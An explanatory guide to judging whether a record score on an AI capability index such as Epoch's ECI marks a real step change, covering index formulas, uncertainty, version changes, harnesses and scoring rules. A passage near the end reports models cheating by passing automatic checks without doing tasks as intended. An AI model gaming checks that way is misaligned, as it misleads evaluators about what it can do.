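# How to judge whether a record score on an AI capability index is a step change

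## What a record score could mean

In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in artificial intelligence, gave OpenAI's new model GPT-6 Astra a record score of 167 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rates AI models by their general ability. Another company's model had set the previous record, 165, two days earlier. The two-point rise might mean that AI had made an unusually large advance, or only that the record had gone up again, as it does every few weeks. Telling which requires knowing how the scores are calculated and how inaccurate they can be.

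### Benchmarks, indices and the frontier

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as mathematics problems or faulty computer programs to repair, with a scoring rule. Any one benchmark tests a narrow range of abilities, and it no longer separates the top models once they score close to its maximum, which testers call saturation. An aggregate capability index avoids this by combining each model's results on many benchmarks into one number, so that models from 2023 and 2026 can be placed on the same scale. The ECI calculates this number with a statistical model that estimates every AI model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together.

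Only differences between ECI scores are meaningful, because the scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI set it by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model of June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, the leading model of August 2025. Twenty points is therefore how much the best models improved in those roughly fourteen months. By Epoch's rough conversion, a gain of 5 points corresponded to about a doubling of a model's time horizon when the index launched. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate. If that conversion still holds, a rise from 165 to 167 means the model can complete tasks about a third longer at the same success rate.

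A record is a score higher than that of every earlier model, and the frontier trend is the line that best fits successive records over time. Epoch AI finds that this line has risen 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In another analysis, which starts in April 2024, Epoch AI finds a rise of about 15 points a year.

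The leading model changes often. Epoch counted 17 changes between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, with a median stay at the top of about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's news article *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. GPT-4 had led for roughly a year. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Epoch counts changes between models, so the 17 include times when one of a company's models overtook another. Globaia, a site that charts Epoch's data, counts only changes between companies and lists 12 from March 2023 to November 2026.

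Whether a score is a record also depends on the index. On the Intelligence Index run by the company Artificial Analysis (2026), GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 in September, so there was no clear record.

### Why a record alone proves little

If progress is steady, a new leader should beat the previous one by about two points. At 14 points a year, the frontier rises about 1.9 points in seven weeks, which is how long a model typically stays at the top. The actual margins are similar, with a median of 2.2 points between successive leaders among the 13 reasoning models that Epoch AI lists as leading the index on release, from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The gaps range from 0.3 points, when GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5, to 6.0, when o1 passed o1-mini.

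When progress is steady, almost every strong release sets a record because it comes later than the models it has to beat. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both from July 2026, were exceptions. They scored 161.1 and 161.6, just short of the 162.5 that Claude Fable 5 had reached in June. The gaps were so small that either model could have set a record with a little luck.

Even a field that had stopped improving would produce some records. Suppose all models had the same ability and their scores differed only by chance. The second model would beat the first half of the time, the tenth would beat all nine before it one time in ten, and a run of 200 models would contain about six records (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/200). Epoch's table holds more than 200 models and about three times as many records as chance alone would produce, and the best score has risen by tens of points, so the progress is real.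 But the number of records is a poor measure of its pace, because nearly every strong release would set a record whether the best score was rising by 7 points a year or by 28. Evidence of anything unusual has to come from the size of the record and the scores that follow it.

### Five explanations

On an invented index, the best new model of each two-month period has scored 150, 152, 154 and 156. If the trend held, the next would score 158, but it scores 161. This could mean five things, which lead to different expectations about later scores.

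The least exciting explanation is ordinary progress. Scores vary around the trend line because some training runs turn out better than others, and the model that scored 161 may be a good one on an unchanged trend. In that case, the next releases would score something like 160, 162 and 164, and the 161 model would score about the same if retested.

If the record is due to measurement error, the model's true score is 158 and the other three points are luck, perhaps because the questions drawn or the benchmarks chosen happened to suit it. Later models again score 160, 162 and 164, so waiting for them won't distinguish a lucky score from a good model. Retesting the record-holder on new questions and more benchmarks will, because a lucky score would drop back towards 158.

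A change in the measurement raises scores from some date onwards, while the models keep improving at their old rate. The testers may have allowed more computing time or supplied better tools. The series then runs 161, 163, 165, 167 and stays three points above the old line. Rescoring the older models under the new conditions reveals this, because their scores rise to 153, 155, 157 and 159 and the step disappears.

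Such changes are common. In the summer of 2026, Epoch AI added seven benchmarks to those that feed the ECI. Epoch AI warns that because the ECI fits all the data jointly, scores may shift slightly even for models whose own results have not changed. These shifts are less of a concern because old and new models move within the same fit. Comparisons are less reliable when only some models get new scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in September 2026, but a later version of the model's page, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, lists 57. Anyone who compared the later figure with an old record would see a four-point rise that no new model had produced. Globaia stopped using that index for its chart of the AI race since 2023 because Artificial Analysis had rescored only the newest models for version 5.

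The fourth possibility is a level jump, a one-time rise above the frontier trend, after which progress may continue at the old rate. An exceptionally large training run could cause it, as could a new technique that raises scores only once. The later scores are 161, 163, 165 and 167, the same as after a change in the measurement. Rescoring the older models distinguishes the two, because after a level jump they still score 150 to 156.

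The last possibility is a trend break, a lasting change in the rate at which the frontier rises. In that case, 161 is the first point on a steeper line, and the next scores are 166, 171 and 176. On the day of the record, nobody can distinguish this from a level jump. One release later, the two forecasts differ by 3 points (163 for a level jump, 166 for a trend break), and two releases after that they differ by 9 (167 and 176). Because single models easily stray by a few points, it takes at least two or three more releases to tell the two apart.

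When Claude Fable 5.2 raised the ECI record to 174 in November 2026, Globaia left open whether the jump was a one-off or the start of a steeper climb. The climb has steepened before. Epoch AI found that the frontier rose by only about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards.

A "step change" is either a level jump or a trend break that is too large to be explained by measurement error and the usual scatter. Anyone who uses the term should say which they mean, because the two have very different consequences. On the invented index, where the old rate is 12 points a year, a level jump of 3 points puts the frontier three months ahead of the old trend and leaves it there. A trend break from 2 points per release to 5 puts it 18 points ahead after a year, with the lead still growing. A score can also have several explanations at once. For example, a score of 161 may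 include one point from luck, one from a test that suits the model better and one from a better model.

### Four ways to state uncertainty

Whether three points is a lot depends on how much scores vary by chance, and statisticians have several easily confused measures of that variation.

The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true value. Suppose a model correctly answers 64 of 100 questions drawn at random from a large pool. The standard error of its score is 4.8 percentage points (the square root of 0.64 × 0.36 / 100). Using four times as many questions would halve it.

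A confidence interval is a range built by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated uses. The usual 90% interval extends about 1.64 standard errors on either side of the estimate, which here gives 56% to 72%. If many testers each drew their own 100 questions and built an interval this way, about nine in ten of the intervals would cover the true rate, but no tester would know whether hers did. Epoch AI publishes 90% intervals for all ECI scores except the two that fix the scale. GPT-5.5 Pro's score of 161.7 has an interval of 159.0 to 164.9.

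A 90% credible interval contains the true value with 90% probability, given a statistical model and prior assumptions. People often misread a confidence interval as meaning the same thing. Suppose that before the test the analyst expected a success rate of about 56%, based on similar models, and her uncertainty was also 4.8 points. Her prior estimate and the test result then get equal weight, so her new estimate is 60%, with an uncertainty of 3.4 points and a 90% credible interval from 54% to 66%. A colleague who had expected 70% would get a different interval from the same test.

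A prediction interval is a range expected to contain the next observed score. It accounts for both uncertainty about where the trend line runs and the scatter of individual models around it, so it is wider than the uncertainty range for the line alone. For a record set on 3 September 2026, Epoch AI puts the line at 165.3 and the 90% prediction interval at 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra's score of 167 is inside that interval. Judging a new model only by the uncertainty in the line is an easy mistake, and it makes ordinary scores look like step changes. If an analyst knows the line to within 1 point but models commonly score up to 3 points away from it, a score 2 points above the line is not unusual.

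### The order of the checks

An analyst first needs to know how the index turns benchmark results into a number, because the meaning of a two-point gap depends on what goes into a point. The analyst then checks whether testers measured the new model in the same way as the old ones. This check comes early because a change in measurement can look exactly like a level jump, and statistical analysis of the published scores can't tell the two apart. After that, the analyst needs the uncertainty of the single score, which sets the smallest difference worth discussing.

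The easiest claim to check is that a model beat the previous best score. For GPT-6 Astra, this means checking whether 167 is really higher than 165. It is harder to show that the score is above the frontier trend, meaning higher than steady progress would have produced by that date anyway. Whether the trend itself has changed can only be judged later, from the scores of models that don't exist yet when the record is set.

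## How an index turns many benchmarks into one number

Averaging each AI model's benchmark scores would give a fair comparison only if every model had taken the same tests. But few testers run the newest benchmarks on old models, and developers stop running the oldest ones once every new model passes them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method behind the ECI to deal with these gaps. Its data covered 179 models and 38 benchmarks but contained only 1,324 of the 6,802 possible scores, an average of about seven per model.

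### The formula

Ho and colleagues assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises roughly in line with its capability, unless the benchmark is so hard that the score stays near 0% or so easy that it stays near 100%. An S-shaped curve called the logistic function behaves this way:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has a single capability value, which is the same on every benchmark. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The difficulty is the capability at which a model scores 50%, and the slope sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. If all the tasks are about equally hard, the slope is steep, because a model that can do one of them needs only a little more capability to do most of them. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

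Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4 on the ECI scale. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The table lists the scores the formula predicts for models of different capability.

| ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
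| 162 | 79% | 97% |
| 167 | 85% | 99% |

ARC-AGI separates models very well around an ECI of 145 and hardly at all above 160. WeirdML separates them less sharply but over a wider range. Scores rise from 20% to 80% over about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

Educational testers use nearly the same formula, called item response theory, to compare students who took different exams. They apply it to each question, but Ho and colleagues apply it to a model's overall score on each benchmark because results for individual questions are often unavailable.

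### Fitting the formula and fixing the scale

The 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes make 255 unknown numbers. Ho and colleagues' program starts from rough guesses and adjusts them all together to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, a method called least squares. The program also applies a small penalty to large values, called regularisation. Without it, a model with perfect scores on all its tests would have no finite capability, because the curve never quite reaches 100% and a higher capability would always fit slightly better.

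Two of the 255 numbers must be chosen by convention because the data cannot determine them. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty does not change the differences between them, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1, which fixes the scale's zero and the size of its unit. On that scale GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65.

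The public index instead fixes the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The raw gap of 0.84 between them becomes 20 points, so one raw unit equals about 24 points. This puts GPT-4 at 125, close to the 126.2 in a later Epoch AI table. The conversion can't create or remove a jump, because a gain that is three times as large as another on the raw scale is also three times as large in ECI points. The public index uses the same formula, although Epoch AI now fits it with a Bayesian method instead of least squares.

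### How models without a common test end up on one scale

Suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a new model scores 50% on a hard one, and neither has been tested on the other benchmark. A third model scores 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, these scores put the third model 10 points above the easy benchmark's difficulty and 10 points below the hard one's. The hard benchmark is therefore 20 points harder than the easy one, and the new model is 20 points ahead of the old one.

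Relying on a single linking model makes this comparison unreliable. If bad luck had lowered that model's score on the hard benchmark from 27% to 20%, the estimated gap between the old and new models would have grown to 24 points. With many linking models, such errors largely cancel out. Ho and colleagues therefore excluded every model with results on three or fewer benchmarks.

### What happens near saturation

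When a model's capability rises by one point, its score on a benchmark rises by slope × p × (1 − p), where p is its current score as a fraction. The value of p × (1 − p) is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.029 at 97%, about 8.6 times smaller. One extra ECI point therefore adds about 5 percentage points to an ARC-AGI score of 50%, but only 0.6 to a score of 97%.

The index infers capability from benchmark scores, so where a score responds only weakly to capability, a small error in the score produces a large error in the estimate. If luck raises an ARC-AGI score from 50% to 51%, the capability implied by that score rises by only 0.2 points. A lucky rise from 97% to 98% adds 2 points, about the usual margin between one record-holder and the next.

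The least-squares fit gives little weight to scores near saturation. The predicted score there is almost the same over a wide range of capabilities, so any capability in that range can match the actual score. The estimate therefore depends on the few benchmarks that the model has not yet saturated.

Suppose a model takes ten benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1 and random errors of about 5 percentage points. If it scores around 50% on all ten, the standard error of its capability estimate is 0.6 points. If it scores 97% on eight of them and 50% on the other two, the standard error is 1.4 points, almost exactly what the two unsaturated benchmarks would give alone. If it scores 97% on all ten, the standard error is 5.4 points, more than a third of the frontier's recent yearly progress.

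When few benchmarks are informative, it is also easier to mistake strength on one kind of task for general progress. Suppose a model scores 10 percentage points higher on one test than its general ability would suggest, perhaps because its developer trained it heavily on that kind of task. If the model scores near 50% on all ten benchmarks, the excess raises its estimated capability by about 0.4 points. If the test is one of only two that the model has not saturated, the same excess raises the estimate by about 1.9 points, which could be enough to set a record.

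These figures assume equally large errors at every score, but errors tend to be smaller near 100%, where scores have less room to vary. Epoch AI allows for this in its Bayesian fit. By its formula, the capability estimate from a benchmark is about 2.9 times less precise at 97% than at 50%, rather than 8.6 times. The standard error for the model with ten nearly saturated benchmarks falls from 5.4 points to 1.9. Epoch AI also leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%.

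Some benchmarks have a ceiling below 100%. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a perfect model scores about 95%, and the formula treats the missing 5% as tasks too hard for the model.

The curve is also flat at the bottom. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them. When a model is the first to do well on such a benchmark, its score provides much of the evidence for the benchmark's difficulty and part of the evidence for the model's capability. That model may well be a new record-holder, and later models' results can change both estimates.

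### Averages and votes

Artificial Analysis builds its index more simply. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index as a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general), with each category counting for 25%. A model that gains 20 percentage points on every coding test and improves at nothing else gains 5 points on the index. Readers can easily see which tests caused a jump.

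In an average, a rise from 50% to 57% on a test counts as much as a rise from 90% to 97%, although on the ECI's curve the second requires about 4.5 times as large a gain in capability. If the curve is right, an average understates a large gain by a model that already scored near the maximum on most tests. Once models reach the maximum on a test, that test can't contribute to a jump in the average. Replacing it with a harder test solves this but changes the scale.

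Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, needs no fixed set of questions. It calculates ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, according to its *FAQ*. The probability that one model beats another is a logistic function of the difference between their ratings. If model A wins 60% of its votes against B, and B wins 60% against C, the formula predicts that A will win 69% against C. Arena multiplies the ratings by 400 and adds 1,000 to make them look like chess ratings, a step it calls "purely cosmetic".

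Ratings from votes can keep rising as long as voters can tell which answer is better. A jump means voters choose the new model much more often than its predecessors, but the reason may have little to do with ability. When Arena adjusted its ratings for the length and formatting of answers in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most frontier models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Without such an adjustment, a model's rating could jump because it writes longer answers with more headings. A large advance in research mathematics might barely change the rating, because few voters ask questions at that level or can judge the answers.

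### Is one number enough?

The ECI formula gives each model a single capability score. This makes sense only if models that are better at one kind of task are usually better at others too, which is the case. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79). The formula also predicts scores well where there is enough data. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

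However, some of the prediction errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software bugs, Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than the formula predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests geography with images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a similar pattern. Its analysis finds the weighted sums of benchmark scores that account for the most variation between models. The first sum accounts for about half the variation and gives the benchmarks fairly similar positive weights, so it amounts to a measure of general capability. The second gives positive weights to tests in which a model acts as an agent, such as by operating a computer, and negative weights to tests of vision and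 advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on the second sum are all versions of Claude, and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI.

The evidence for this second dimension is weak. The dimension is barely larger than what random data of the same size would produce, and Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores. The prediction errors that Ho and colleagues found also suggest a second dimension, but they aren't independent confirmation because they come from essentially the same data.

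Epoch AI offers two explanations for why a single dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on all kinds of tasks. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers improve many of them at once because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. But a model that sets a record should also be better at untested tasks in the deep world, while in the contingent world it may be better only at the kinds of tasks its developer worked on. Epoch AI treats Claude's uneven profile as slight evidence for the contingent world.

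If the abilities are partly separate, the choice of benchmarks can affect which model holds the record. Adding several coding benchmarks to the index would favour models that are especially good at coding. Even splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information.

Epoch AI's separate indices for mathematics and software engineering help show how broad an advance is. Epoch AI explains that a model scoring 155 on the general index and 160 on the mathematics index does as well on mathematics benchmarks as a typical model with a general score of 160, but less well on the rest. A record on the general index is better evidence of a broad advance if the model also leads in both subjects than if it leads only in software engineering.

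### The dispute over units

Epoch AI calls the ECI scale linear, meaning that a rise from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as a rise from 140 to 150. It is possible to accept the index's ranking of models but reject this claim. Benchmark results show which of two models did better, but the number of points between them depends on the curve used to convert scores into capability. Ho and colleagues chose that curve largely because it was simple and had roughly the right shape.

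They also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%. It fitted the data about as well as the S-shaped curve, accounting for 86.8% of the variation in scores compared with 86.4%. But going from 90% to 97% takes 4.5 times as much capability as going from 50% to 57% on the S-shaped curve, and the same amount on the straight line. A good fit alone therefore doesn't show that the index's points are equally spaced. The choice of curve matters less for an index of many benchmarks, because a model near the top of one test is often in the middle of another.

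In principle, a change of scale could therefore create a jump or remove one. The invented index in the previous section had scores of 150, 152, 154, 156 and then 161. If every score were multiplied by ten, the last gain would still be 2.5 times as large as the others. But compressing the scale above 156 so that 161 became 158 would remove the jump without changing how the models rank.

One way around the problem is to translate points into benchmark scores. Epoch AI has published a chart of expected scores on three mathematics benchmarks at each ECI level. In the data behind it, LLaMA-33B is about 10 points ahead of Llama 2 7B (109 to 98) and solved 44% of the school-level problems in GSM8K, compared with 17% for Llama 2 7B. GPT-5 is about 10 points ahead of o3-mini (150 to 140) and solved 25% of the much harder problems in FrontierMath, compared with 11% for o3-mini. These percentages stay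 the same however the index is scaled, though people can still disagree about whether going from 11% to 25% on FrontierMath is a big advance.

A model's ECI predicts its score on a particular benchmark accurately only on average. At their high reasoning settings, o3 and GPT-5 mini both have an ECI of about 144, but o3 solved 10% of the FrontierMath problems and GPT-5 mini solved 20%.

Another argument for the ECI is its close fit with time horizons, which come from a different kind of measurement. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with the time horizons that METR, an organisation that tests AI models, had found for the same models. They used about 60% of the models to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest to check it. The R² was 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm. The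 R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. On the fitted line, the time horizon doubles about every 4.5 ECI points, close to Epoch AI's rough figure of 5.

This supports the ECI's spacing only if the logarithm is the right way to measure time horizons. Suppose that on the invented index a model with a score of 150 has a time horizon of one hour, and that the horizon doubles every 5 points. If scores then rise steadily to 152, 154, 156 and 158, the horizons rise to 1.3, 1.7, 2.3 and 3.0 hours. Each gain in hours is larger than the last, so progress speeds up on a chart of hours but is steady on the index.

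The choice of units therefore matters more for claims about a trend break than for claims about a level jump. If the last model scores 161 instead of 158, its time horizon is 4.6 hours instead of 3.0, and it stands out on both charts. Only a sharp bend in the scale between 156 and 161 could explain away its lead, and that bend would need its own cause, such as a change in the benchmarks that measure models in that range.

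## Checking that the new score was measured like the old ones

Within a few days in early September 2026, Artificial Analysis scored GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on three versions of its Intelligence Index. Astra scored 61 and Fable 5.1 scored 66 on the first version, 55 and 57 on the second, and 53 each on the third. Neither model had changed, but the company had replaced some of the tests. New scores can also stop being comparable with old ones for other reasons.

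### Index versions

In version 4.2 of the index, released on 4 September, Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond, which the top models had saturated, and added two tests of office work that together carry 25% of the weight. In version 4.3, it moved to a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, in which models complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. It also replaced a banking test with AutomationBench-AA, a set of workflows across several business applications.

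Scores on the new versions were much lower. Claude Fable 5 led the index in July with 60, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but scored 50 on version 4.3. Astra scored 53 on that same version, three points more than Fable 5, but anyone who compared its score with the July figure would conclude that the best models had become worse.

The scores also fell by different amounts. In the table, the older scores of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol come from version 4.1, and the others come from version 4.1.1. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Terra* lists Opus 5 at 63 on version 4.1.1.

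| Model | Version 4.1 or 4.1.1 | Version 4.3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | −12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | −12 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | −13 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61 | 53 | −8 |

No fixed correction converts scores from one version of the index to another, because each model gains or loses points according to how well it does on the tests that were added or removed. Based on the first three rows alone, subtracting 11 or 12 points from Astra's old score would give an estimate of about 50 on the new version. Astra scored three points higher than that estimate, a difference as large as its entire lead over Fable 5.

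The same change widened Astra's lead over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, from four points on version 4.2 to six on version 4.3. Astra scores 19.2 percentage points higher than Sol on the new Terminal-Bench, which makes up 10% of the index, and about 9 points higher on AutomationBench-AA, which makes up 5%. Together, these two tests account for about 2.4 of the six points.

In October, Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its index, which gave half its weight to four newly added tests. The later score of 57 on the company's Astra page comes from this version.

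Scores can change even when the list of tests stays the same. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the AI models that graded answers on three of its tests and moved a fourth test to a newer dataset and grader. Most models' scores changed by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). Fable 5 had led the index by only one point in July, so an update like this could have changed which model ranked first.

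### Old scores that move

The ECI changes less visibly. Different editions of Epoch AI's data put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.3, 161.7 and 162. In the data that Epoch AI used on 1 September 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 and the next record-holder, Claude Fable 5, scored 162.5, a lead of 0.8 points. Taking GPT-5.5 Pro's score from another edition would have made the lead 1.2 or 0.5 points.

Gemini 3 Pro's score changed more, from 154.0 in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* to 153.1 in the September data. Because Epoch AI fixes GPT-5 at 150, Gemini 3 Pro's lead over GPT-5 shrank from 4.0 points to 3.1, or by almost a quarter. The revised score was well within the earlier 90% interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

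Old scores change because Epoch AI fits all the data together. Suppose a model scores 27% on a new benchmark with a slope of 0.1, and the fit puts the benchmark's difficulty at 170, which implies a capability of 160. Later, several other models take the benchmark and do better than expected, so the fit lowers its difficulty to 167. The first model's 27% now implies a capability of 157, although nobody has retested it. The model's overall score falls by less than three points because it also has results on other benchmarks.

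If Ho and colleagues are right that they overestimate the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, the first model to do well on those benchmarks may get an index score that starts too high and falls as more results arrive. Gemini 3 Pro's revision fits that pattern, but one model is weak evidence.

Because two scores are fixed, new data can also stretch or compress the whole scale. Suppose new data reduce the raw capability gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 5%. Epoch AI still sets that gap at 20 points, so every other gap grows by about 5% in points. A model at 167, which is 17 points above GPT-5, would then move to 167.9. The further above 150 a model scores, the more its score changes, so the change is largest at the frontier.

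Comparing models within one edition removes these problems, but the scoring method may also change over a longer series. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* scored each reasoning setting separately and put GPT-5 nano at 138.8 on its high setting. The September 2026 data contain one score per model, and GPT-5 nano's is 141.1. According to Aigazine's *Epoch AI Updates Capability Index with Stronger Benchmarking Method*, Epoch AI now takes each model's best result across all settings. This new rule may explain part of the 2.3-point rise, and new data may explain the rest.

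Taking the best result can also favour models tested at more settings. If a model is equally good at five settings and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point, the highest of the five scores will be 1.2 points too high on average, while a score from a single setting would have no upward bias.

### The harness

A model's score depends on its harness, meaning the software, prompts, tools and budget testers use to run it. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize foundation, reports two scores from the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, which uses OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to a model during a long task. OpenAI gave the higher figure in its launch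 announcement.

The gap of 37 percentage points can't represent progress between models, because the same model produced both scores. If ARC-AGI-3 made up a tenth of an averaged index, changing the harness would raise Astra's total by 3.7 points.

ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the like-for-like figure because the Standard harness is the same for every company's models. There is also a case for using the 99.9%. People who use Astra with OpenAI's features may get results closer to that score, and a neutral harness may understate the ability of a model trained to work with particular tools. But an analyst who prefers the 99.9% would need to compare it with the previous leader's score in a harness that suits that model equally well.

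Harness effects are often much smaller. In the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis runs Terminal-Bench 4.0 with a simple program called mini-swe-agent, and Astra scores 59% to Sol's 40%. In a separate index of coding agents, the company runs both models in Codex, OpenAI's coding program, and Astra scores 56% to Sol's 37%. Astra leads by 19 points in both cases. Changing the harness does little harm to a comparison if it affects both models equally, but an analyst can only know this if somebody has tested both models in both harnesses.

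Small technical changes affect scores too. Between versions 4.2 and 4.3 of its index, Artificial Analysis improved how it sends large page images to models in GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about long documents. Astra's score went from 33.2% to 31%, and Sol's from 28.2% to 27%. Some of each drop may be chance, because models don't give the same answers every time. GDP.pdf makes up 10% of the index, so the drop lowered Astra's index score by only about 0.2 points.

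Epoch AI uses a consistent setup when it runs benchmarks itself. But the ECI also includes results from other sources, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that these generally come from different harnesses for different models. An analyst can check whether a record depends on these outside results by seeing whether the new model also leads on the benchmarks that Epoch AI ran.

### Effort and budget

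Most leading models now have several effort settings, which control how much they reason before answering. Artificial Analysis tested Astra and Fable 5.1 at five settings each on version 4.3.

| Effort | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 46 | 47 |
| Medium | 50 | 49 |
| High | 51 | 51 |
| Extra high | 52 | 53 |
| Maximum | 53 | 53 |

Astra's score varies by seven points between effort settings, which is more than its six-point lead over Sol when both use maximum effort. At low effort, Astra scores one point less than Sol at maximum effort, so comparing those two scores would make OpenAI's new model look slightly worse than its old one.

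Comparing models at the same named setting is a good start, but "maximum" may mean much more computing for one model than for another. Cost per task helps to show such differences. Astra costs $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at maximum effort, where it is about 60% more expensive than Sol. Astra used fewer tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) than Sol and cost more only because OpenAI charges more for each one. Longer reasoning therefore doesn't explain Astra's six-point gain, although Astra may need more computing per token.

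Testers also limit how long a model may work, and a looser limit could raise the scores of models that work slowly but well. Artificial Analysis used to run a version of Terminal-Bench that stopped models after 100 steps or a million input tokens. In June 2026 it moved to a version with a limit of 250 steps and no token limit. This change alone is unlikely to have produced a jump, because Artificial Analysis found that the limits in both versions mainly stopped models that were stuck in a loop, and it saw no consistent effect on performance.

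### Scoring rules

Testers also have to decide what counts as success. On AutomationBench-AA, Artificial Analysis gives partial credit for each objective a model completes, but no credit for a task in which the model breaks a rule. Astra scores 68.5% this way. In the same runs, it completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of tasks. Both figures are informative, but comparing one model's partial-credit score with another's share of fully completed tasks would create a large, meaningless gap.

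Cheating makes scores harder to compare because testers can count it in different ways. A model cheats when it passes a task's automatic check without doing the task as intended. METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours, or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted runs in which the model cheated. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, completes 50 as intended, cheats on 20 and fails 30. Its success rate is 50% if cheating counts as failure, 62.5% if the tester leaves those runs out, and 70% if cheating counts as success.

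Such differences can change a time horizon greatly. The horizon is usually the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. If the success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer, raising it by a few percentage points makes the horizon much longer. The highest of METR's three estimates is at least 24 times the lowest, a difference of about 4.6 doublings. By Epoch AI's rough conversion of five ECI points per doubling, this is about 23 points, or more than a year and a half of progress at the frontier's recent rate.

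All three ways of counting runs in which the model cheated have drawbacks. Counting them as failures may underestimate a model that could have done the task honestly. Counting them as successes gives the model credit for an ability it hasn't shown. Leaving them out works only if the model cheats equally often on easy and hard tasks, and it may well cheat more on tasks it can't do.

METR does not consider the estimates robust. It had already warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that figures above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three estimates exceed that limit. Comparing Sol's 71 hours with an older model's score would be misleading unless METR treated cheating the same way for both.

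### Faulty questions and training on the test

In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It examined the 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. If those tests accepted only the solution their writers expected, a model that solved all 500 problems in other ways would score about 84%.

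OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training (contamination). A model that has memorized the published solution can pass a test that rejects other correct solutions, so a rise from 80% to 90% might come from recall rather than better coding skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well, and Epoch AI rated it "Flawed" in September.

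Correcting a benchmark can make scores jump even when models haven't improved. Artificial Analysis used to stop grading programs in SciCode, a scientific coding test, after 60 seconds, so it marked some slow but correct programs as wrong. It raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the test. If it had applied the new limit only to new models, they would have looked better at coding, compared with older models, than they were.

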